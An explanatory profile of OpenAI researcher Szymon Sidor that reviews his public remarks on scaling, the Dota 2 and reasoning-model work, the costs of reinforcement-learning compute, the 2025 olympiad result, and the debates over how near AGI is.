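# Szymon Sidor's public statements on AGI progress and scaling, on X and elsewhere

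## Who Szymon Sidor is and what he has posted

Szymon Sidor is a Polish computer scientist and a Technical Fellow at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He has worked there since about 2017, much of the time alongside Jakub Pachocki, a friend from secondary school who is now the company's chief scientist. Together they worked on OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2, then on the language model GPT-4, and then on the early ideas behind models that work through a problem before answering. This work is the main reason to care what Sidor thinks about two disputed questions: how much AI will improve if companies keep giving it more computing power, and how close it is to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary.

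### From robotics to OpenAI

In *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Before AGI*, Sidor said he came to AI through the first *Iron Man* film, which made him want to try robotics. He also said that every American university he applied to except MIT turned him down. He blames his English, which he calls terrible, and thinks MIT accepted him because it didn't require an English exam. He already had a computer science degree from Cambridge. The Org's *Szymon Sidor*, a profile in an online directory of company staff, also lists a master's degree in mechatronics from MIT, internships at Dropbox and the AI company MetaMind, and work as a research engineer at Vicarious, a now-defunct AI start-up.

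Robotics disappointed Sidor, and he thought about dropping out. He stayed because of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which first interested him as a problem in distributed computing. A friend showed him that you could split the training data among many machines, let each one work on its share, and combine the results. He started reading papers and rebuilt Deep Q-Network, a DeepMind program that had learned to play Atari games. It surprised him that such a thing worked at all. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, he knew he wanted to do AI. His interest in getting many computers to train one network was a slightly unusual starting point, since many of OpenAI's early researchers arrived with a theory of intelligence, but it turned out to be much of the job.

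DeepMind was his first choice, but it rejected him after asking theoretical questions about machine learning that he could not answer. OpenAI attracted him because it had serious money and people he respected from the Polish programming scene were going there. Its stated mission of building AGI did not attract him, and he said the idea "sounded honestly a little bit BS to me initially". He remembers an early company offsite at SpaceX where someone on stage told the SpaceX staff not to vote, then asked everyone who expected AI within five years to raise a hand. He and Pachocki smirked at each other. He thought nobody in the room knew the answer, so excluding the SpaceX staff could hardly make the count less accurate.

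Sidor and Pachocki have known each other since secondary school in northern Poland. They also attended the school's computer science camps, which Pachocki recalls took up about two months of every year. Sidor says they were more like colleagues then and became best friends only later. They influenced each other. Pachocki was writing a doctorate in theoretical computer science and expected true reasoning machines to take a very long time, until AlphaGo changed his mind too. One of his first practical experiences with deep learning came while catching up with Sidor. Both men resigned when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, as *Three high-level OpenAI researchers have quit* (2023) reported at the time, and both soon returned.

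### What Altman credits to the pair

In September 2025 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published a short tribute on his blog, *Jakub and Szymon* (2025), because he thought the two "have not gotten enough public credit". His list of what they did is also a short history of how OpenAI's methods developed.

It begins with reinforcement learning (RL) and Dota 2. In RL, a program acts, something scores the result, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely, without anyone showing the program the right answer. Sidor likes how little this assumes. He says that given an environment, some actions and a reward, "it feels like you can do anything". Dota 2 is hard for RL because two teams of five players make thousands of small decisions before anyone wins or loses. Sidor had to play for about 500 hours before he could follow what was happening on the screen.

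At the time, much of OpenAI's effort was going into new RL algorithms. Sidor and Pachocki instead took an existing algorithm and built the infrastructure to run it on far more computing power. This approach, called scaling, improves a model by training or running it with more computing power, usually with more data and a larger network as well. Pachocki says they did not expect it to succeed. They planned to scale the method until it failed, learn from the failure, and start again. It never failed, and what should have been a quick diagnosis became two years of making the system bigger and removing bottlenecks. In 2019 it beat the reigning world champions.

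Altman's account agrees with Pachocki's. He says the two wanted a baseline and meant to find out where RL would break, at a time when most people in the field thought that scaling it up would not work. Neither Altman nor Pachocki is a neutral witness, but the story is more persuasive because the pair were looking for a failure, and people who invent a triumph afterwards tend to claim they saw it coming. The story also helps to explain Sidor's outlook, since in his first large project at OpenAI he looked for the limits of scaling and did not find them. But most intellectual work lacks the clear score and unlimited practice that a game offers.

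GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, depended on a different kind of training, called pretraining. In this first and broadest stage of making a language model, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. To predict well, it has to pick up grammar, many facts and some of the patterns of argument. Altman writes that Sidor and Pachocki led this stage for GPT-4. When Pachocki became chief scientist in May 2024, Science in Poland's *Polish computer scientist announced as Chief Scientist at OpenAI* credited him with spearheading the model's development and called Sidor one of the project's leading researchers.

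Altman says the pair also drove the initial ideas behind reasoning models, together with "Ilya and Lukasz", meaning Ilya Sutskever, Pachocki's predecessor as chief scientist, and the researcher Lukasz Kaiser. A reasoning model is a language model given a further round of RL, in which it attempts problems, writes out intermediate steps, and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that led to good answers. When OpenAI (2025) launched two such models, o3 and o4-mini, it described them as trained to think for longer before they respond. This training applies the trial-and-reward method from Dota to a network already trained on a large part of what people have written. Reasoning models also gave companies a second way to use more computing power. Besides putting more into training, a company can let the finished model work longer on each question, which researchers call test-time compute.

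Altman also credits the two with much of the infrastructure behind OpenAI's scientific discoveries and with "significant progress exploring new paradigms", but he gives no details of either. He doesn't separate Sidor's contributions from Pachocki's anywhere in the post. He says Pachocki once called Sidor "indefatigable", and he compares their partnership to famous ones in past research labs.

Sidor and Pachocki have different jobs, which they described in August 2025 on an episode of OpenAI's podcast, *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* (2025). Pachocki said he sets the research roadmap and decides which technical path the company will bet on. Asked what he does, Sidor answered "Random things", then said he mostly does "IC work" (individual contributor work, meaning research or engineering rather than management), with perhaps a little leadership. So when Pachocki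 talks about where AI is going, he is also describing a plan he is in charge of, while Sidor has less authority over that plan and is probably closer to the daily work.

### The record on X

Searches for Sidor's name and likely handles found no X posts by him and did not establish which account is his. How often he posts, what he posts about and how people respond are unknown.

X shows little to visitors without an account, which makes it hard to search from outside, and posts are usually recorded elsewhere only when a reporter or blogger quotes them. Reporters have more reason to quote people with senior titles than hands-on researchers, who seldom make the news. Science in Poland, for example, quoted an X post in which Pachocki thanked Sutskever for introducing him to deep learning, because it was covering Pachocki's promotion.

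Anyone looking for Sidor's opinion on the autumn 2026 argument about slowing AI down will quickly find Pachocki's, and could mistake it for Sidor's. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reported that Pachocki had called for an industry-wide slowdown on the same day that OpenAI put the work of its AI agents at 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Sidor may agree, but Constantin's article is about Pachocki's position, and two people who have worked together for the better part of a decade can still disagree about how fast an industry should move.

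Sidor's remarks can also be misattributed to his colleague Pachocki. The website that hosts the transcript of *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead* provides a ready-made citation that lists Pachocki as the only author, and readers may use it when quoting Sidor.

### Where his views are on record

Sidor has spoken at length in public at least twice, both times with Pachocki in the summer of 2025. The *Before AGI* conversation came out on 31 July and runs for 65 minutes. It covers the pair's school days, their daily work, automated researchers, and whether the world should have many AI labs or few. The OpenAI Podcast episode, *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead*, followed on 15 August and lasts 40 minutes. Its chapter list on OpenAI's forum page includes how to explain AGI, the automation of scientific discovery, and problems with benchmarks.

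According to the University of Warsaw, Sidor took part in a debate there on the future of AI in 2023, two years before the podcasts, with Altman and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. IDEAS NCBR, a Polish AI research centre, organised it. The university's notice lists the speakers but doesn't describe their arguments, so Sidor's position at the time can't be determined from it.

Without the posts, a reader certainly loses some evidence. A person who posts on X chooses the subject and the timing, so a post is evidence of what was on his mind as well as what he thought about it. It also gives his exact words and a date. The date is useful because opinions in this field can go out of date within months, and by December 2026 both podcasts are well over a year old. Strangers can also reply to a post, and he then has to defend the claim, qualify it or ignore them.

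On the other hand, posts are short, and people at AI companies write many of theirs amid the excitement of a product launch. A confident sentence on X may be a considered forecast or a joke, and readers often can't tell which from the context. An hour-long interview gives people time to explain their reasons and to make admissions that would look odd in a launch-week post, such as Sidor's remark that his employer's founding purpose once struck him as BS. The interview is therefore the better source for working out why someone believes something.

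One weakness of these interviews is that neither host is an outsider. The interviewer on *Before AGI* knew Pachocki before he joined OpenAI and introduces the two guests as the duo that made the company great. Andrew Mayne, who hosts the OpenAI Podcast, says on air that he came to work at OpenAI through his obsession with GPT-2's outputs. A sceptical economist or a rival researcher would have pressed the guests on different points.

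With two guests, it is also harder to tell what Sidor himself thinks. Asked about OpenAI's early days, he said that Pachocki had covered the technical challenges well and that he would "just talk about the vibes". He summed these up as imposter syndrome, describing quiet lunches at which famous researchers thought hard before they spoke. He therefore gave no technical account of his own at that point. When Pachocki makes a claim and Sidor says nothing, Sidor may agree, or it may just not be his turn to speak.

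Sidor's memory and the podcast transcripts are also unreliable in places. In the SpaceX story, Sidor first says Altman was on the stage, then says it may have been Elon Musk. The transcripts of the two podcasts give different surnames for the pair's old computer science teacher. In the OpenAI episode, a passage about using ChatGPT to illustrate the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle, appears under Sidor's name, but it ends by asking the guests to define AGI, so it must be Mayne's. A later story about a colleague who had never heard of the International Mathematical Olympiad appears under Mayne's name but sounds much more like one of the researchers. Long answers in which Sidor draws on his own working life are safe enough to attribute to him, but a stray sentence in a quick exchange needs checking against the recording.

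## Scaling and reasoning models: his case and the objections

Sidor talks about AI progress mostly as an engineer. In *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor*, the host, Aleksander Mądry, asked the pair what building AI is like from day to day. Sidor talked about bugs, which he said had been a theme of his whole time at OpenAI. Pachocki credited him with a more general observation, that neural networks "really want to learn". A network will usually improve even when its training code contains a mistake, though less than it could have, and because nothing crashes, the mistake is easy to miss. If that is right, a good part of AI progress comes from finding what is holding networks back.

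Sidor's favourite collaboration with Pachocki was a hunt of this kind. Their networks would sometimes spike at random, and one day the two decided to go through the calculations piece by piece until they understood why. In another story from the conversation, about pretraining, the engineers had taken shortcuts because handling terabytes of text is hard, and the batches of text that the network read were not properly random samples. The pair spent a few days designing a fix and a few more building it, and got a modest improvement. The transcript attributes this story to Pachocki, but Sidor may have told it, since a minute later Mądry asks whether Pachocki has anything to add.

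The best source for a direct statement by Sidor about scaling is Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), a podcast with Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Sidor said that scaling up algorithms the team already had was "usually the fastest way to get improvement". He estimated that the Dota project had involved perhaps a few person-weeks of machine-learning science and said almost everything else was engineering. When Altman asked what AI researchers were neglecting, Sidor said they kept adding features to their models and did very little to understand existing methods and their limits. His example was a Facebook team that had fixed the bugs in an image classifier and found that it could learn from much larger batches, and therefore much faster, than people had believed.

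He also told a story about the limits of clever design. A colleague, a very good engineer, spent three months writing rules for a Dota bot by hand. While Sidor was on holiday, Pachocki built an RL bot in a week or two that beat it. So by November 2017 Sidor was fairly sure that simple learning methods could still be improved a lot, and that the way to do it was with engineering and computing power. This view leaves open how long the improvements will last and what they will cost.

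### What the Dota 2 project measured

The 2017 bot played one against one. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019), which Sidor and Pachocki co-wrote, describes how the five-a-side system that followed, OpenAI Five, learned to play.

Several times a second, the network received about 16,000 numbers describing what its team could see and chose one of at least 8,000 possible actions. Five copies of the network controlled the five heroes. The system practised against its latest version in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest. It was rewarded for winning and, to a lesser degree, for things like gathering resources, because a game involves about 20,000 decisions and the result alone gives little indication of which ones mattered. An existing RL algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, then adjusted the network, and the cycle repeated.

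The novelty was the scale. Compared with AlphaGo, the batches were 50 to 150 times larger, the network was 20 times larger, and training lasted 25 times longer. The run used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, equivalent to a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second for 770 days. OpenAI said in 2019 that it had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms but found that it mainly needed scale. OpenAI Five lost matches at the 2018 world championship, but a new version trained with eight times more compute beat the 2018 version in 99.9% of games.

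That comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the team kept changing the code and the game itself during those months. When Berner and colleagues trained a new system from scratch with the final setup, it used about a fifth of the compute and won over 98% of its games against the original, which suggests how much the changes mattered. The engineers could only build that setup because of what they learned from the original run, but a fivefold reduction is still large. It fits Sidor's emphasis on getting the details right at least as well as it fits the simpler explanation of bigger computers.

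The paper also reports that, in early training, a batch eight times larger made learning only about two and a half times faster. The team was therefore using roughly three times as much computing in total to reach the same skill sooner. That is reasonable for a company that wants results quickly, and the team suspected the speedup would improve later in training, but it was less than proportional. The team expected the method to work for any contest between two teams that a computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of times in parallel, which is a much smaller category than intellectual work.

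### RLSlow and the night at the office

RL on the Dota network began with random play, whereas RL on a pretrained language model begins with a great deal of knowledge. Pachocki explained on *Before AGI* that such a model, asked to solve a maths problem, would write out the steps it predicted a person might write. This is closer to impersonation than to thinking, and there was no reason to suppose that a human's way of working through a problem would suit a network that works quite differently. OpenAI wanted the models to develop their own ways of reasoning, so it used RL, which rewards success whether or not a person would have reasoned the same way. Pachocki said this took a lot of bug fixing. The reasoning that eventually emerged was still in readable English, but it differed from the models' initial reasoning.

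The turning point came in mid-2023, in a research project called RLSlow. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the project's first results made the team confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and Sidor stayed at the office that night. He says they were trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" within their lifetimes, and wondering how to alert people, rather than thinking about benchmarks or products.

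Pachocki is recalling this three years later, and he gives no figures for what they had seen. Sidor's remarks are consistent with his account. On *Before AGI*, Sidor said that he did not believe in very fast timelines when he joined OpenAI, and that his view is "obviously very different now". The result would understandably affect these two people in particular, because they had already watched one RL system improve for two years without reaching the limit they were looking for. Now the same kind of training seemed to work on a model that could discuss almost anything.

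### What the next step costs

OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models o1 and o3 allow a rough check on how well RL scales. They show scores on a version of the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American secondary-school students. As RL training compute grew by a factor of 10,000, the score rose from about 26% to about 88%. A factor of 10,000 is four tenfold steps, so the 62 points come to about 15.5 points per step:

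score ≈ 26 + 15.5 × log₁₀(C / C₀)

where C is the compute used for RL and C₀ is the amount at the start. A straight line on this kind of chart looks like steady progress, but the bill behind it grows very quickly. If the starting point cost one unit, the four steps added 9, 90, 900 and 9,000 units, so the last 15.5 points took about nine-tenths of all the compute. Doubling the compute buys fewer than five points. A fifth step would add 90,000 units and carry the line to about 104%, which no exam allows. The curve therefore has to flatten on this exam. On a harder one with the same slope, a company would pay ten times as much as before for another 15 points or so.

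Researchers disagree somewhat about the shape of the curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped one:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the success rate, R₀ its starting value, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which training has delivered half of the possible gain, and B the steepness. Progress is slow, then fast, then nearly stops. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues, however, that the flat part usually arrives only at a late stage that most training runs never reach, and that a straight line like the one above fits well enough before then. But its forecasts were highly reliable only up to twice the compute used for the fit, and even in that range they were more reliable for mathematics than for coding or planning. They therefore give little support to either optimistic or pessimistic predictions about the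 next tenfold increase in compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and training settings also change predictably with compute. This helps engineers avoid wasting a large run, though the run still needs a lot of compute.

The early steps also took little extra compute because RL was a small part of total training. Suppose RL starts at 1% of pretraining compute. Multiplying it by ten raises total training compute by only about 9%. The next tenfold step brings RL level with pretraining and raises the total by about 80%, and the one after that multiplies the total by five and a half. Each later step multiplies the total by nearly ten. When xAI launched its model Grok 4 in July 2025, its own chart suggested that it was already using about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. So when Sidor called the pace of progress "absolutely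 amazing" that August, in *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead*, he was describing a period in which RL had brought unusually large gains for the compute it added. I think this is the most serious problem for anyone who extrapolates from those years.

A company can also let the finished model think for longer. On the same kind of test, a hundredfold increase in test-time compute typically raises scores from around 20% to 80%, about twice the gain per tenfold step that RL training gives. But the company pays for training once and for thinking on every question. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI, acknowledges in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that going from three minutes of thought to three hours, and then to days and weeks, becomes much more expensive. Pachocki replied on the OpenAI Podcast that some results are worth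 it. A new technology useful to many people could justify far more computing than any single user would buy, though this does little to justify long thinking on everyday questions.

The arithmetic also assumes the training method stays the same, but engineers keep improving it. In the Dota project, the final setup needed only a fifth of the compute to overtake the original system. A reduction of that size for a reasoning model would turn the next tenfold increase in compute into a doubling. But a company would have to find a new reduction for every step. Pachocki sees new algorithms largely as discoveries researchers make while scaling up, so the company may also need the bigger computers to find them.

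Better pretraining might also answer the cost objection. That objection looked strongest in 2025, when large pretrained models such as GPT-4.5 had disappointed people and RL seemed to be the main way left to improve models with more computing power. One explanation at the time was that pretraining still worked but RL offered more improvement for the money. Pachocki's essay gives that explanation some support. He writes that with improved pretraining, OpenAI's models have become much smarter even when they don't reason in words. He gives no figures, but he is unlikely to be boasting, because he raises the point as a problem for monitoring, which is harder when a model doesn't write down its reasoning.

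That counts against the idea that pretraining had reached its limit, and it fits Sidor's habit of looking for ways to get more out of existing methods. It doesn't change the RL arithmetic. Pretraining can also improve through bigger budgets or better methods, and only better methods answer an objection about cost.

### Data and generalisation

Even if computing were cheap, deep learning would still need far more data than a person does to acquire a skill. It also tends to learn the shallowest pattern that fits the data, so it can fail when a task differs from what it has practised. RL helps most where a computer can mark millions of attempts, as in mathematics and programming. It helps less with long-term strategy, or with noticing that a project has drifted off course, because there are no set answers to mark against. If this objection is right, more scaling will produce systems that are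 superb at tasks a computer can mark and much weaker at others.

The Dota project supplies some of the best evidence that AI systems need far more experience than people do to learn. OpenAI Five had about 45,000 years of practice. Someone who played eight hours a day for ten years would have had less than a ten-thousandth of that. Berner and colleagues found that the system couldn't learn more from each game by reusing its data, since using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. OpenAI Five played only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and when OpenAI tried 25, the system didn't reach professional level in time for the final. OpenAI acknowledged that needing this much experience could be impractical outside a game or simulation.

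Sidor described the problem himself in 2017. The one-on-one bot lost to a professional who had bought a particular item early and saved up more of its charges than the bot had ever seen. The team then made the bot sometimes buy that item during training, and it learned what the item did. Later the team let a crowd play the bot on about 50 computers, and the crowd found plenty of other exploits. Sidor had expected this, because a bot can only learn from what it encounters in its environment. His remedy was a richer environment, and it partly worked. OpenAI Five lost only 42 of its 7,257 games against the public in 2019, although many of its wins came from people abandoning the game. It could also play alongside human teammates, despite having trained only with copies of itself.

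People who built the reasoning models see the same weakness. In Latent Space's *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), Ashvin Nair, who worked on o1 and o3 before leaving OpenAI, discusses how RL fails to generalise beyond its training data. Pachocki, who is in charge of research at OpenAI, concedes in *An Alien Mind* that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than hard-to-quantify ones.

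Better pretraining may help here, since a model can learn to predict text on any subject people write about, even when there are no correct answers to check against. But Pachocki's remark that the models have become smarter doesn't show whether they needed less data to get there, or whether they handle tasks unlike those they were trained on any better.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI needs deep new ideas to keep improving. Sceptics point out that mathematicians who know a field can usually follow an AI-generated proof without learning new concepts, and infer that the models are recombining what people already know. But an AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, involved coordinating thousands of agents in parallel, which looks a lot like the long-range planning that RL supposedly can't teach. Many small improvements might also add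 up to something that looks like a deep idea. Sidor's career supports this reply, at least for AI research itself, because the Dota team made a great deal of progress through bug fixes, engineering and a few person-weeks of machine-learning science.

A more direct test would be to train a large model on everything except general relativity, give it one textbook on the subject, which is how students learn it, and test it on research problems a good graduate student can solve. This is hard to do with existing commercial models because their training data already includes the subject.

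## How near AGI is and what would show it

In the podcast *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead*, Sidor said that a few years earlier he and Pachocki were still trying to settle what AGI should mean. One idea was a model that could solve every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual world contest for secondary-school students. He reasoned that a model this good at mathematics should be able to disrupt any field that people can describe mathematically. In July 2025, a month before the podcast came out, an OpenAI model solved five of that year's six problems.

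That left the model one problem short of the old standard, but Pachocki no longer thought the standard was a good one. He said that a few years ago, holding a conversation, solving maths problems and doing research all seemed like one ability. They have since turned out to be quite distinct, and AI already has the first two. He now cares most about whether AI can automate the discovery and production of new technology, which he thinks is "not that far away". This standard is harder to meet than the old one, whereas people often accuse AI companies of loosening the definition of AGI when it suits them. The new standard is also vaguer, so it would be harder to show that a system had failed it.

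Sidor called GPT-4 his "personal AGI moment" because it sometimes surprised him, which describes his reaction more than the model's abilities. He didn't offer a new definition of AGI. He gave no date for it when the three men discussed definitions and benchmarks in the episode *AGI progress, surprising breakthroughs, and the road ahead*, and no date appears in a written recap of the whole episode.

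Sidor came closest to a forecast when discussing AI's economic impact. He was annoyed by headlines that put it at only 3% or 5% and treated that as a sign of hype or a slowdown. Ten years earlier, he had worked on a program meant to tell whether a sentence was positive or negative. When Pachocki tried it on a few film reviews, it classed "this movie is not bad" as negative. Sidor guessed that AI's economic impact back then would have been something like 0.00001%, and saw no reason why it couldn't be 10% in a year and 20% in two.

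Sidor's offhand numbers imply a growth rate. Going from 0.00001% to 3% is a 300,000-fold increase, or about 3.5 times a year for ten years. At that rate, 3% becomes about 10.6% after one year, 37% after two and 132% after three, which is impossible if the figure is a share of the economy. His 10% therefore continues the trend, while his 20% already implies a slowdown. He didn't say what the 3% was a percentage of. It could be a share of output, a share of tasks or an addition to growth, so nobody can check whether the figure reached 10% when he predicted.

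Sidor was more careful about benchmarks. Pachocki had described two problems with them. Models now match the best people on many standard tests, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. Researchers have also learned to train models that are much better at maths than at, say, writing, so a high maths score is a weaker sign of general ability than it once was. Sidor added that researchers live in a bubble. Programming contests matter to him because they were a big part of his life, but someone who cares about history might want to see something else. He likes to look at how people use ChatGPT, since they bring it all sorts of problems, though he admitted that this measure has many pitfalls. Pachocki pointed out that usage figures would miss a single costly invention that benefits millions of people.

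### The 2025 olympiad result

Pachocki values olympiad problems because they require little knowledge but a lot of thought, and earlier models knew a great deal but could not think hard for long. Sidor said that two years earlier a model would have failed to multiply two four-digit numbers.

OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced the result in a statement reproduced in the discussion thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). The model worked under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no internet or tools. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and then had to agree on the score. Each problem is worth seven points, so the model's five full solutions earned 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

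Wei stressed how long the problems take people. He estimated that the best humans need about 0.1 minutes per question on GSM8K (school arithmetic), one minute on MATH (a harder benchmark), ten minutes on the AIME and 100 minutes at the IMO. He also said the model relied on general-purpose RL and test-time compute, with no method designed for the olympiad. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) calls this the most impressive part of the result. It is also the most relevant part to AGI, because a general method might work on problems outside maths.

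Some commenters on the thread distrusted the score because OpenAI had arranged its own grading. That doubt soon mattered less, because Google DeepMind's Gemini model also solved five problems and the IMO's own coordinators graded it. The difficulty of the problems is a better reason for caution. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the five problems rated between 5 and 25 on a scale of olympiad difficulty, and that in May a Google model had already solved an American olympiad problem rated 30. On this view, the gold medal revealed little new. But Epoch AI also notes that no model did well at first when the American olympiad took place in March, so the ability was only months old.

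Whether the method is general is harder to settle. One commenter argued that a proof is easy to verify in principle, because it can be translated into a formal language and checked by a program. Training might therefore have produced something like an internal proof checker, which wouldn't help with messy real-world tasks. Specialised systems had also improved at olympiad problems, so solving them can't require general intelligence. This argument shows that we can't tell from the olympiad score whether OpenAI's method was general, though it doesn't show that the method was narrow. We would need to see the same model do well at something quite different.

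Programming contests are a small step in that direction. The heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo sets an open-ended task with no single correct answer, though it still gives every entry a score. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model there. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* reports that an OpenAI model won easily a year later.

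Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, raised a different objection, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog that July. Contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt thought that long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards might all be obstacles to AI doing such research. His concerns were sensible and may still apply in other fields, but within a year AI helped to settle an 80-year-old research question in mathematics.

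OpenAI's researchers were also pleased with how the model handled the sixth problem. On the podcast, Pachocki, not Sidor, said that the model had correctly identified that it had made no progress. Noam Brown said much the same in The Decoder's *OpenAI's math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better*. He also said a correspondent had sent him a problem that the models kept failing. The new model failed too, but this time it recognised that it couldn't solve it.

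A model that recognised its limits would be valuable to researchers, since an expert can lose hours finding the mistake in a plausible proof. But a model that gave up on every hard problem would also have given up on problem six. One olympiad problem and an anecdote aren't enough to tell whether a model recognises its limits. That would require measuring how often it gives up on problems it could have solved, and how often it confidently presents a wrong solution to problems it couldn't.

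### The argument after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about a week before the podcast came out, and many people found it disappointing. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) replied in September with *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*.

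His best argument was that more frequent releases made GPT-5 look like a smaller advance than it was. OpenAI released only one intermediate model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so GPT-4 looked like a huge leap. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 it released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and its competitors were releasing strong models too, so people compared GPT-5 with a model they had been using a few months earlier. The improvement over the original GPT-4 was very large, and about as large as the trend predicted. Another commentator whom Zvi quotes pointed out that OpenAI gave the name "GPT-5" to a fast, cheap model and could have saved it for the one that won gold at the olympiad.

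This answers the narrow claim that GPT-5 disproved anything. Zvi allowed that Krishnan had a reasonable case if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. For longer periods, he compared Krishnan to someone who hears in 1906 that the risk of a great-power war is growing and declares in 1911 that the danger has passed. The comparison is fair, but the same reasoning could be used to defend a wrong prediction, because no amount of waiting can refute a forecast that has no deadline. Zvi did hold people to the dates they gave. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and Zvi judged that it was writing about 40%. Zvi also said he would be very surprised if Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by the end of 2026 came true.

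The strongest sceptical argument on the page is a comment by Thane Ruthenis under Zvi's essay. Ruthenis agreed that AI was improving rapidly but denied that it was getting closer to AGI. He compared it to Cyc, a decades-long project whose staff wrote down human knowledge as logical rules. They hoped the system would eventually know enough to start learning by itself, but it never did, even after 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years of work and about $200 million. AI companies now pay experts to write questions, model answers and practice environments, and Ruthenis thinks they are making the same bet with more money. He says the result would behave just like a general intelligence if computing were unlimited, but he expects the computing to run out well before then.

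If he is right, progress will look steady for years and then become unaffordable, and GPT-5 could be on trend without being evidence about AGI. But the comparison with Cyc is weak because Cyc's staff could only write down what people already knew, whereas RL can reward a solution no expert has thought of. Ruthenis was also less certain than his tone suggests. He gave about a 20% chance that language models would become transformative or catastrophic, and said they might be transformative within the decade if they could handle tasks that take a person more than a month.

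Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, saw a more specific gap, which is that current models stop learning when their training ends, while a person keeps learning on the job. He thought this alone made the models clearly not AGI, but that fixing it might not need much more computing. Pachocki agreed that the problem was important in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), where he called continual learning "the key" and said OpenAI was building it. By April 2026, a common reason for doubting that AGI was near had become part of OpenAI's research plan, though it isn't clear from this how long the work will take.

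Krishnan was not alone in 2025. Wiblin (2026) recalls that reasoning models made short AGI forecasts popular early that year, but that by the second half people expected AI's big effects even later than they had before those models existed.

### Automated discovery in 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. This forecast was much too low for mathematics. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model helped disprove an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as the company's researchers explain in *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem* (2026).

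In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven.

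That rate is extraordinary for mathematics, because people had tried and failed to solve many of these problems, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes this kind of checking. The same rate would be much less useful in drug research, where it can take months of laboratory work to find out that an idea is wrong. People had also already chosen the problems and stated them precisely, so the 722 papers provide little evidence about whether a model can choose good problems, which is a large part of research.

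OpenAI's research goals bear more directly on that question. The host of Pachocki's April interview described them as an AI system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September OpenAI reported that it had reached the first goal. A human intern usually gets a project from someone else and has a supervisor who notices when the work goes wrong, so reaching that level is evidence that AI can do useful research under direction. The second goal requires AI to provide the direction as well. OpenAI also decided for itself what counted as an intern. Its figure of 3.1 days of AI work for every human workday is similarly limited as evidence, because it measures how much work the agents do and not how much of it mattered.

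METR, an organisation that tests AI models, provides an outside measure. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. In a November 2026 report, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025, and METR found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the horizon after t months would be

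H(t) = 27 × 2^(t / 3.6) hours

It would reach 160 hours, a month of full-time work, in about nine months, around late summer 2027. Ruthenis thought language models might become transformative at that length. By March 2028, OpenAI's date for an automated researcher, it would be about 590 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks.

Success half the time is a low standard for unsupervised work. If a project consisted of five 27-hour tasks, each depending on the one before, a model that got each right half the time would finish about 3% of such projects. It could do much better by noticing its failures and trying again, so the ability that Pachocki and Brown praised after the olympiad may matter as much as the horizon itself. Failures are easiest to notice when answers can be checked, as they could in METR's tasks, which are also largely about software. METR found that models were improving on work that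 is hard to score, but an exact horizon for such work is difficult to establish.

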